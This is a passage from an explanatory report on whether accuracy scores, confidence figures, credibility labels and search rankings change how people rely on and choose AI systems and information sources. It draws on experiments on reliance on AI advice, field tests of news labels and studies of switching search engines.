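Advice on a yes-or-no question matters only when it contradicts the person's own answer, and then exactly one of the two is right. Suppose the model is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

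a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the person 60 per cent, the model is right in 0.32/0.44, or 73 per cent, of their disagreements. Over 100 questions they would disagree on 44, with the model right on 32 and the person on 12. She cannot tell which 12 she got right, so she would score highest by switching to the model's answer every time. If she switches only sometimes, more or less at random, whether her score rises or falls depends on which of them was more accurate to begin with.

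| Model right | Person right | Final score if she switches in 30% of disagreements | If she switches in 50% | If she switches only when the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| 60% | 80% | 74% | 70% | 92% |

Suppose seeing an accuracy figure leads her to switch to the model's answer in half of their disagreements instead of 30 per cent. She gains four points if the model is better than she is and loses four if it is worse. If they are equally good, she trusts the model more but her score doesn't change. The much larger gains in the last column come from telling good advice from bad. An average doesn't help with that, because it is the same for every answer.

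*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants tried to detect deception. Participants were right 51 per cent of the time, and the model was right 87 per cent of the time. Showing people the model's accuracy, or an explanation of its answers, made them accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. Their scores rose only because the model was much more accurate than they were.

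Many experiments in this field use tasks at which people do little better than chance, so anything that makes them defer to a good model will appear to help.

### Twenty answers against a long record

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task again with 1,224 people and varied three things at once. The stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. The accuracy shown on the halfway screen for the first 20 dates was 55 or 95 per cent. The model's confidence in each answer was between 50 and 80 per cent for some participants and between 80 and 100 for others. In the second half everyone saw the same answers from the model, so any differences came from what people had learned about it.

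The table gives the effects in that second half as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| | Stated accuracy, 90% v 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% v 55% | Confidence, high v low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No reliable effect |
| Final answer matches the model's | 0.15 | 0.35 | No reliable effect |
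| Trust, by questionnaire | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.77 | No reliable effect |
| Belief that each answer is right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The comparison slightly favours observed accuracy, because it differed by 40 points between groups while stated accuracy differed by 30. Even per point, observed accuracy had about three times the effect on switching. Higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if they had seen the model do well.

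High confidence scores convinced people that an answer was probably right but did not make them more likely to adopt it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants used the confidence score as a starting point when they were next asked for their own estimate on the same scale. If so, a questionnaire about belief would overstate how much a confidence score changes behaviour.

Rechkemmer and Yin think people rely too heavily on so few answers. Whether that is fair depends on how many of the answers were right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 17,000 tries, so anyone who saw that result had good reason to conclude that the 90 per cent did not apply to these dates. It would get 16 or fewer about one time in eight, so the 80 per cent in the first experiment by Yin and colleagues was compatible with a stated 90. Adding 16 out of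 20 to a test in which the model got 450 of 500 right gives 466 out of 520, which is still 90 per cent. A stated 60 per cent would rise only to 61. The stated figures should therefore have kept most of their influence, unless participants suspected that the earlier cases were different.

This means that users will weigh a public record against their own experience, which depends partly on luck. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and many people each check 20 of its answers. About one in eight will find no mistakes, and about as many will find four or more. A record of thousands of answers could correct both impressions, but it won't correct them by much if people respond to their own 20 answers as strongly as the participants in these experiments did.

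The halfway screen can be read more hopefully. Participants never found out which of the model's answers were right, so "observed accuracy" was itself a published score, a very short track record on questions they had just answered themselves, shown next to their own result. People paid attention to that score and mostly forgot the one from the instructions, even though the earlier score was on screen throughout. People may prefer a score that clearly applies to them, and the experiments do not show that they ignore scores in favour of experience.

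### Does it help to explain the percentage?

Perhaps people make little use of a figure such as "75 per cent" because it means little to them. A study by He and colleagues tested this on 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Everyone saw an AI system's advice before making a final decision. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75 per cent accurate. A third group read the same figure and was told that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French trains.

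Showing participants the 75 per cent figure had no measurable effect. Those who saw it followed the system about as often as those who did not, and their final decisions were right 55 and 54 per cent of the time, respectively. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent among participants who were also shown a comparison. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so a participant who copied all its answers would have scored 70 per cent, well above all three averages.

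People who knew the subject of their comparison said they understood the system better, but they did not use it any better. One participant objected to the comparison with French trains because they had never taken one. Others distrusted weather forecasts, and so distrusted the system on loans too. A quarter of those who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was clear enough on its own. In a follow-up, 248 people each worked with all three comparisons. They were far more familiar with forecasts and vaccines than with French trains, but they relied on the system equally in every case.

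He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got only 43 per cent of the loans right, partly because the researchers had included hard cases. Someone who believes she is right 80 per cent of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, however well she understands the figure. This remains a guess, because the main experiment did not measure what people thought of their own ability. But it agrees with the finding by Yin and colleagues that people followed the model more after learning how badly they had done themselves. The stated 75 per cent may also have been too low to impress anyone. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy of 70 per cent had no more effect than no figure at all.

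### A figure for each answer

A confidence score on each answer should be more useful than an average accuracy figure, since it can help people tell which answers are worth following. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 72 people, who guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Worded this way, the score is a track record for a very narrow kind of case, and the researchers checked that the model's confidence matched its results.

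When participants could not see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or close to chance. When they could see the score, they switched more often if it was above 80 per cent, as one would hope, but their final accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the participants were also hard for the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so switching could add little. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the model's. With 72 participants, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but not a large one.

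Part of the trouble was that participants had nothing better to turn to. In the earlier example of passport and tax questions, the low score for tax was useful because it led the user to check the official guidance. In the census experiment, people who saw a low score fell back on their own guesses, which were right 65 per cent of the time overall, compared with 75 per cent for the model.

Zhang and colleagues also gave nine people a chart of how each fact about a person had contributed to the model's answer. When the model was confident, these participants switched to its answer no more often than people who saw no extra information. Nine people is a very small sample, but the experiment doesn't support the hope that people can spot a weak answer from the reasons behind it.

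People often don't notice when an AI system's confidence score is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three possible answers. The AI system was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60 per cent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for the third. After practising with it, participants said whether its confidence seemed too low, too high or about right. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident system and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one judged it correctly, and most thought the confidence was about right.

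People benefited less from the system's help when its scores were wrong. They adopted 40 per cent of the underconfident system's suggestions, 57 per cent of the accurate one's and 70 per cent of the overconfident one's. Help from the system with accurate scores raised their own accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was 6.5 points with the underconfident system, because people turned down good advice, and 7.2 points with the overconfident one, because they accepted bad advice. On questionnaires, the three groups reported trusting their systems about equally.

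Anyone who keeps a public record could find such a bias and publish it, so Li and colleagues tested what happens when users are told about it. They told another 126 people whether their system's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, marked each practice answer, and reported the overall score. About three quarters of those with a biased system now recognised the bias. But they lost trust in the system altogether, including in its answers, which were as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to adjust the confidence scores, for example by subtracting ten points from scores that were ten points too high. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident system but rejected more right ones, and their results did not improve. A report of miscalibration may thus be more useful to the vendor, which can correct the confidence scores before anyone sees them.

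### Days of use and the order of mistakes

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, but *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave 51 American gig drivers access to a scheduling tool for seven days. The drivers carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn, using past earnings in their city. The drivers rated their trust in it at the end of each day, and they found out every evening what they had actually made.

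Trust averaged about 3.7 out of 5 on days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated, compared with 3.2 on other days. This is a slightly odd measure of accuracy, because a tool that always estimated too low would count as accurate every day, and a vendor could gain trust by lowering its estimates. Over the whole trial, drivers felt they had earned about the estimated amount 49 per cent of the time, more 23 per cent of the time and less 28 per cent of the time, so the tool's errors were fairly balanced.

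Trust also rose during the week, by about 0.13 of a point a day among drivers who felt that earnings had fallen short and hardly at all among the others, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. People may forgive a useful tool, or its harshest critics may simply have dropped out, since 18 of the 51 drivers did not complete all seven days.

Some drivers saw a single estimate and others saw a range, from a bad week to a good one. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors, but ranges raised it. Cautious wording, which described what an average driver would earn instead of what "you" would earn, made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. A driver who has seen a range knows that a bad week might bring in much less, and so can have one without concluding that the tool is broken.

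People's trust in an AI system also depends on when it makes mistakes. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had classified, either as threats to a military site or as harmful content for children. For most participants, the system raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point, so its accuracy was 13 out of 14, or 93 per cent, wherever the mistake came. Trust still varied with the timing and seriousness of the mistake, especially for social media images, where less was at stake.

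Freel and colleagues cite two earlier robot studies with conflicting results about which mistakes are worst. Trust fell most in one study when the robot failed at the end of a task, while severe failures at the start did more harm in the other. They worry that a designer could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends well. This would not change a long accuracy record, because an average over thousands of answers is the same in any order.

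People can think a system's accuracy is changing when it is not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a system that marked objects in pictures. All groups thought it became less accurate, although its accuracy stayed constant. Participants who corrected its marks by hand rated it as less accurate than those who only noted whether it was right. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, people thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy again stayed constant.

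Someone who edits a chatbot's work every day may feel sure that it has got worse. She may be right, as users of GPT-4 might have been in 2023, or she may just be tired of correcting it. Dated scores on the same set of questions could settle this better than her impression, which can't settle it alone.

### From prediction models to chatbots

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran a similar experiment with a language model. They gave graduates school science questions and gave doctors descriptions of patients to diagnose. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. In the main studies, the researchers simulated the assistant so that they could control how often it was right.

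The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The assistant showed a confidence score with every answer, and the scores in the doctors' version were accurate, but the doctors' general trust in the assistant still decided many of the cases. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so part of the pattern may come from doctors who knew less and therefore both trusted the assistant more and made more errors.

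The assistant then adapted to each user's trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved final decisions by up to 20 per cent. A forced pause also made people accept fewer wrong answers, but it did not help those who rejected right ones. The benefits held when a real language model replaced the simulated assistant.

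A counter-argument that appears only when someone is too trusting is a kind of warning, but it is very different from the notice under most chatbots, which is the same for every answer. It requires knowing how much the user trusts the assistant. In the experiments, people reported their trust after each problem, and the researchers' attempts to infer it from behaviour alone did not work well.

Unlike most of the people in these experiments, chatbot users seldom find out which answers were right. A pensioner who gets a wrong reply about the winter fuel payment may not learn of it until the tax bill arrives. Without a halfway screen to override it, a stated accuracy figure might keep more of its early influence than it did among the speed-dating participants. Chatbots also answer in fluent paragraphs and rarely attach a number.

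The pensioner also has no first answer of her own to switch from, so she only has to decide whether to follow the chatbot's reply or check it. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability a, a wrong answer would cost her L, and checking costs c and always finds the truth. She should check when (1 − a) × L is greater than c. If a mistake would cost £150 and checking takes £10 worth of her time, she should check at 90 per cent accuracy, because following the reply would cost her £15 on average. At 95 per cent the average loss is £7.50, so she should not check. The chatbot's average accuracy is enough for this decision, even though it would not show her which replies were wrong.

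Someone comparing two AI systems' scores side by side would have to respond to the difference between 90 and 95 per cent accuracy. Participants in the speed-dating study responded in nearly the same way whether they were shown 90 or 95 per cent, but each saw only one figure and so had nothing to compare it with.

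## What did credibility labels on search results and news do?

Participants in laboratory experiments see an accuracy figure because researchers show it to them. People who search the web or read the news can ignore ratings, so their behaviour is a more realistic test of user choice. Some ratings of web pages are visible, such as a badge beside a headline or a panel about a website, and leave the decision to the reader. Others are hidden and affect a search engine's ranking of results, and the reader may never know they exist.

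### How Google's quality raters work

Google has more than 10,000 Search Quality Raters around the world, according to a company video transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*. Before they start, they study a public manual and take a test on it. The manual was 182 pages long after a September 2025 update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

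Raters judge whether a page is trustworthy. Google explains that a rater assessing a recipe might look up whether the author has cooking credentials and whether other food sites have praised the author's work. Raters also judge how well a result serves the person who typed the query, on a scale called "Needs Met". A page can do well on one and badly on the other. The official guidance on inheritance tax, for example, is trustworthy but no use to someone who asked about the winter fuel payment.

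Google uses raters' marks to judge its ranking system as a whole, not to move individual pages up or down. In Google's words, "Nobody is deciding that any given source is 'authoritative' or 'trustworthy'." Google describes a typical test in which a rater looks at two sets of results for the same query, one from the current version of Search and one with a proposed change. According to Google (2022), every proposed change goes through an evaluation that includes feedback from raters.

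Suppose Google is considering a change that gives more weight to links from official bodies. Raters compare the old and new results for 500 queries and prefer the new ones for 300. If Google adopts the change, a tax charity's page on the winter fuel payment may rise in the results even though no rater has seen it. A page that a rater marked down may also rise. Ratings influence ranking indirectly, by helping Google decide which changes to keep, which is what Google (2023) means by saying that they "don't directly influence ranking".

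Raters' marks therefore amount to an internal accuracy record for Google's own product. Google acts on the marks but doesn't publish them, though it does publish the manual that raters follow. The marks now cover some AI answers too. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines*, the September 2025 update added examples of how to rate AI Overviews.

### A field test of visible ratings

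NewsGuard rated news sites before it began testing chatbots. Its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it corrects errors, discloses who owns it and repeatedly publishes false content. A browser extension puts a shield beside links to the site in search results and social media feeds, green for a score of 60 or more and red for a lower one. Users can click the shield to see the details of the rating.

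*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the shields change what people read. The researchers surveyed 3,337 American adults twice in early summer 2020 and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension. At the second check, 80 per cent of that group still had it running. The researchers also had records of the websites that 968 of the participants visited. The test lasted three to four weeks, until 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging for the extension and the shields stopped showing ratings to anyone who didn't pay.

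The shields made no measurable difference to the average participant. People with the extension visited both reliable and unreliable sites about as often as people without it. Their trust in the media did not change, nor did their belief in false claims about covid and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect a change in reading of about 0.09 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on NewsGuard's scale if the quality of people's news reading had a standard deviation of ten points.

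One reason for the result is that most participants had little room to improve. In the two to three weeks before the test, more than 65 per cent of participants visited no unreliable news sites, and the sites people read had an average score of 87.6 out of 100. Another reason is that the labels were seldom on screen. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where the extension would have shown several ratings side by side.

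The exception was the tenth of participants with the least reliable reading habits. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4 per cent while the extension was working, and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after 1 July. Aslett and colleagues think these readers gradually learned which sources to avoid, which would explain why the gain was larger after the ratings had gone. But the group contained only about 97 of the 968 participants, divided between those with the extension and those without, and the researchers looked at it only after finding no effect overall. The result is weak evidence that the labels work on heavy readers of unreliable sites, but it's a good reason to run another experiment on them.

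Chatbot users may have more to gain from a rating than these news readers did. Most of the news readers already used reliable sites, whereas many chatbot users use ChatGPT, which did poorly in the Which? tests.

### Why ratings do better in surveys

Visible ratings look much more effective in surveys. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023), 1,627 Americans said how likely they would be to share each of 24 headlines, half true and half false, laid out like Facebook posts. Some participants saw a rating of one to five stars for the source on half of the headlines. Some of these participants were told that eight professional fact-checkers had supplied the ratings, and others that 970 ordinary people had.

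The table shows how much less willing participants who saw ratings were to share false headlines than those who saw none, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Who rated the sources | False headlines with a rating | False headlines without a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 8.4 points lower | 6.4 points lower |
| Ordinary people | 4.2 points lower | 3.5 points lower |

Participants were as willing as before to share true headlines. A fall of 8.4 points is a little under half a step on the six-step scale participants used, which ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

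Most of the fall also appeared on headlines that carried no rating. Stars on some headlines seem to have reminded people to consider whether any of the headlines were true. The stars also gave people information, because the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines widened about twice as much for headlines with fact-checkers' ratings as for those without. But a reminder probably works best on someone who has just read a paragraph about trustworthiness ratings, and its effect may fade after weeks of seeing the same shield.

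Kim, Moravec and Dennis, in *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings*, ran two similar experiments, with 590 and 299 people, on invented headlines about abortion from invented news sites. A rating of 1.1 stars generally made people believe a headline less, while a rating of 4.9 stars had little or no effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who shop online expect high ratings and notice only low ones. If the same is true of AI systems, a public accuracy record would do more to put people off an inaccurate system than to attract them to an accurate one.

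The ratings in those experiments affected what participants said they would read, like or share only by changing what they believed. Participants were also more likely to believe headlines that matched their own opinions on abortion.

Another difficulty arises when only some sources have ratings. Kim and colleagues found that people became more suspicious of unrated sources, even after reading that the feature was new and that some ratings were not yet available. Celadin and colleagues cite earlier research by Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others that found the opposite effect with warnings. When fact-checkers attached warnings to some false headlines, people took the unmarked ones to be true. The kind of label may explain the difference, since a site without stars looks unproven but a headline without a warning looks as if someone has checked it. A public AI record that covered only the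 leading systems could therefore harm the reputation of a good small one.

The largest effect came from an experiment in which participants had scores of their own. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, 415 people used a simulated social network and tried to gain as many followers as they could by liking, sharing or flagging 80 posts. Comments under each post indicated whether it was true. Some participants saw a credibility score from 0 to 100 on every account, including their own. Their own score tended to fall when they liked or shared a false post. These participants were less likely to like or share false posts and more likely to flag them. The scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in how people treated false posts, compared with 1 per cent for a message that spreading misinformation is wrong.

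Other accounts' scores were not much help in judging posts. Accounts that posted true claims had an average score of 55, and those that posted false ones averaged 42, with a wide spread in both groups. Someone who believed only the accounts in the higher half would have been right about six times in ten. Participants probably behaved better mainly because their own scores were public. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to being scored than of how they use other people's scores, but it did not test the two separately.

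The surveys and the field test can be reconciled by how often people encountered unreliable material. In the surveys, half of the items were false and every participant had to look at them. If someone would normally make 100 visits to news sites, three of them to unreliable ones, and a red shield prevents one in five of those three, it prevents 0.6 of a visit. If half of her visits were to unreliable sites, an equally persuasive label would prevent ten, about 17 times as many.

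The studies also measured different outcomes. Celadin and colleagues measured what people said they would share, and people often share without much thought, so a prompt can easily change their minds. Sharing is also public, and Aslett and colleagues point out that people may hurt their reputation by sharing a false story, while nobody sees what they read alone. People mostly use chatbots in private, so the field test is probably the better guide to how a badge beside a chatbot's name would affect them.

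### How far people follow the ranking

The order of search results affects almost everyone who searches. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked the eye movements of American college students as they used Google to answer questions. Some students saw the results in their usual order, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw all ten in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when the descriptions under them were less relevant. Those who saw the reversed list studied it more carefully but still found the right answer less often.

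Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany, and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. With the results in their usual order, up to 80 per cent of first clicks went to the top result, and nobody chose any of the last five. When the order was reversed, about half of the students still found Google's top-ranked result at the bottom of the page, but they spent 38 seconds on the page instead of 17. Relevance affected what they clicked more than position did.

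This more hopeful result has several limitations. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information studies, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They rated the relevance of each result after finishing the task, when they already knew which page had the answer. Half of the tasks were to find a particular page, such as the website of Hamburg's zoo. People can recognise such a page wherever it appears, but it is much harder to tell which of ten pages has the tax rules right.

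Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, asked 3,196 people which result they would click on pages of ten results for questions about covid. The researchers shuffled the accurate results, so those near the top were no better on average than those near the bottom. Even so, the odds of a click fell by 16 per cent with each step down the page. At that rate, the odds for the tenth result are about a fifth of those for the first.

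The same people did not rate higher results as more trustworthy, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect of position on their behaviour. They may have been saving effort, which is sensible when a search engine usually puts a good result first. They did not follow the ranking blindly, either. The researchers placed a false result, such as a claim that covid was a hoax, among the top three on some pages, and only 2.6 per cent of the people who saw one clicked on it. Ranking seems to matter most when people can't tell the results apart by reading them.

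Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested warnings at the top of the page, which could not help people decide which result to believe because they applied to the whole page. The warning they wrote, that the reputations of the sources were unknown, lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Too few people rated the false results to show whether it lowered trust in those as well. Google's banner, which said only that results were changing quickly, had no effect on trust.

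In early 2021 Google introduced "About this result", a panel of information that opens only when someone taps the three dots beside a search result. It does not give the source a score. *Google's latest Search change offers a peek behind the curtain* (Android Police, 2021) reported that Google extended the panel that July to explain why a result had come up. According to Google's help page, the panel lists things such as which search terms appear on the page.

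In 2022 Google announced that people had used the panel more than 2.4 billion times since its launch. That is a tiny share of searches. Google now handles more than 5 trillion a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. Even if it handled only half as many in 2021, and all 2.4 billion uses fell within one year, people opened the panel about once in every thousand searches. The rate would have been higher where the panel was available, since Google was still adding languages in 2022. Google's figure doesn't show how often people chose a different result after reading the panel.

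### Using a record to set the order

These studies suggest that an accuracy record would affect more people if it were used to rank sources than if it were shown as a badge. Moving a page from tenth place to first makes people far more likely to click on it, even if they never notice, understand or believe a rating. NewsGuard's shields could only work if readers did all three, and the average reader's habits did not change. The comparison is indirect, though, because it sets a field test on news readers against experiments with search pages. A fair test would show one group a score as a label and use the same score to sort the results for another.

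For AI systems, the equivalent of a ranking is whatever decides which system answers a question, such as the order of an app store's list, an employer's choice of licence, or a service that passes each question to one of several models. Suppose one system gets 96 per cent of passport questions and 64 per cent of tax questions right, while another gets 80 per cent of passport questions and 90 per cent of tax questions right. If people ask equal numbers of both, the first system is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent. A service that used their track records to send each question to the better system would be right 93 per cent of the time, and its users would never need to look up a score. Forecasting tournaments similarly use past scores when they combine predictions.

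The main objection to hidden scores is that users can't dispute them. A reader who disagrees with a red shield can click on it, read NewsGuard's reasons and visit the site anyway. If a search engine moves the same site to the fifth page of results, she will probably never learn it exists. Aslett and colleagues list downranking among the more intrusive remedies for misinformation, and chose to study labels partly out of concern for people's autonomy and freedom of expression.

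Mistakes in a credibility score also affect more people when the score is hidden in a search ranking than when it is shown as a label. The Australian news site that carried the false story about a Chinese cargo plane had a perfect trust score from NewsGuard. A label showing that score would mislead only the readers who paid attention to it, while a search engine that ranked by it would have put the story near the top for everyone.

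Outsiders can't easily find out what goes into a ranking. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, recalls in *What we know about Google's quality raters* that a Google representative denied in a 2018 tweet, since deleted, that the company used raters' marks for machine learning. She reads Google's later statements as a sign that the marks probably do help to train its ranking systems. Google has published the manual that raters use, but nobody outside the company can check her interpretation.

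A record-keeper can publish the same score that is used to set the order. Williams-Ceci and colleagues cite a study by Robert Epstein and others in which a simple alert reduced the influence of biased search results on people's trust in political candidates. A notice that a service had chosen a system for its accuracy score, with a link to the record, might protect users in a similar way. Judging by "About this result", few people would follow the link. But even a few readers could challenge the record, and vendors with low scores would have a strong reason to look for mistakes in it.

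## Do people choose an AI system by its accuracy?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a published accuracy score leads people to switch AI systems. The indirect evidence covers three groups. Members of the public mostly pick a chatbot without seeing any score. Software developers pay for each use and can often change models by editing a line of code. Organisations buy for many staff at once and can pay someone to compare products.

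### What the public uses and trusts

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent and Gemini for 25 per cent. ChatGPT also came first when YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) asked recent users which tool they preferred, but only 33.7 per cent named it. Some people may use ChatGPT most without liking it best.

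ChatGPT's popularity doesn't seem to depend on its scores. In September 2025 it was the most used tool in the Which? survey but came second from last in the Which? tests. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came top in ISD's test of voting questions, and ChatGPT was still the most used. The tests covered different questions in different countries, so the comparison is rough. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT is the name people remember and most choose it when given a choice.

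YouGov (2026) ranks AI brands by perceived accuracy and by "personal impact", meaning whether people think a tool has improved how they work, think or feel. The two rankings agree at the top but differ below it. Perceived accuracy may depend more on a brand's advertising and confident tone than on whether its answers are correct. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether they have heard of any accuracy ranking.

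Even someone who had read the Which? results would have found them hard to use. Which? gave Perplexity 71 out of 100, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55. Each score combined accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and was based on at most 40 questions. One question gave the annual allowance for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) as £25,000, when it was £20,000. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Meta AI, which scored lowest overall, corrected it. A month earlier, NewsGuard had ranked Perplexity below ChatGPT, so a ChatGPT user with both sets of results had no clear reason to switch.

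Many people trust chatbots without any such evidence. In the Which? survey of 4,189 British adults, 51 per cent used AI to search the web, and 47 per cent of those trusted what they found to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65 per cent of frequent users. A third of respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, though Which? found that ChatGPT cited the discussion site Reddit when asked whether vaping is worse than smoking. About one person in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and one in eight for legal advice.

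For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted different sources on six topics. For information about public services, 71 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 90 per cent for online search and 57 per cent for newspapers and television. These figures may be high for the country as a whole, because the researchers recruited people through an online panel. Of those people, 93 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent nationally in a 2026 survey for the BBC.

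The strongest predictor of trust was regular use. The odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the topic, for people who used them at least once a week as for other people. Age and politics were much weaker predictors. People who use chatbots may find that they work well, or people who already trust them may use them more, and a single survey can't show which. Someone who is used to a chatbot probably feels little need to look up its score, much as participants in the experiments with advisers saw less need to buy data on the confident ones.

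### What ignoring a record costs a voter

Ignoring accuracy scores matters less if most chatbots are accurate enough. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, tested this for politics. Its survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, or about 13 per cent of eligible voters, had asked chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

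The Institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of those subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

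So using an unscored chatbot instead of a search engine did not harm people's general political knowledge. The trials did not compare good chatbots with bad ones, as a track record would. They used a few models in short sessions, during one election in one country. They also tested broad issues, where a reader may get the right general idea despite one wrong sentence. But a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, and some of the answers in ISD's test were misleading enough to risk that. The case for consulting a track record is much stronger for deadlines and tax thresholds than for learning about climate change.

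### Paying people to try another search engine

The closest experiment on switching concerns search engines. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searches on Google. It used a browser extension to record their searches for about ten weeks, and randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

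| What the researchers did with Google users | What happened | Share of the whole group who ended up on Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a search engine and helped them set it up | 1.2% chose Bing | 1.2% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% accepted, and 33% of those kept Bing | about 19% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still on Bing two months later | about 37% |

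The last column follows from the one before it, assuming that nobody who refused the money moved to Bing anyway.

Hardly anyone switched when asked to choose a search engine, even though being asked removed the effort of changing a setting and made people consider the choice. Most Google users believed Google was better. After people used Bing for two weeks, their ratings of its quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and two thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Many of them had therefore stayed on Google because they underestimated Bing, and using it corrected that belief.

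In the third treatment, 38 per cent of the people still on Bing after two months said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. That second group is about 16 per cent of everyone who received the offer, probably many more people than any argument about Bing's quality would have persuaded. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive in this way.

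For some of the people who had accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the least relevant first. Those users noticed and rated Bing's results as less relevant. But Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, though the margin of error allows for a fall of about nine points.

The experiment is a limited guide to chatbots. Its participants came from an online survey panel and were better educated and better paid than the average American, and none used a phone in the study. People may also learn less about a chatbot's quality by using it than they do about a search engine's. Someone who uses a search engine for two weeks can tell whether it finds the pages she wants. A chatbot user learns its tone and speed in that time but seldom learns which of its answers were false, so she could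 easily end up preferring the less accurate system.

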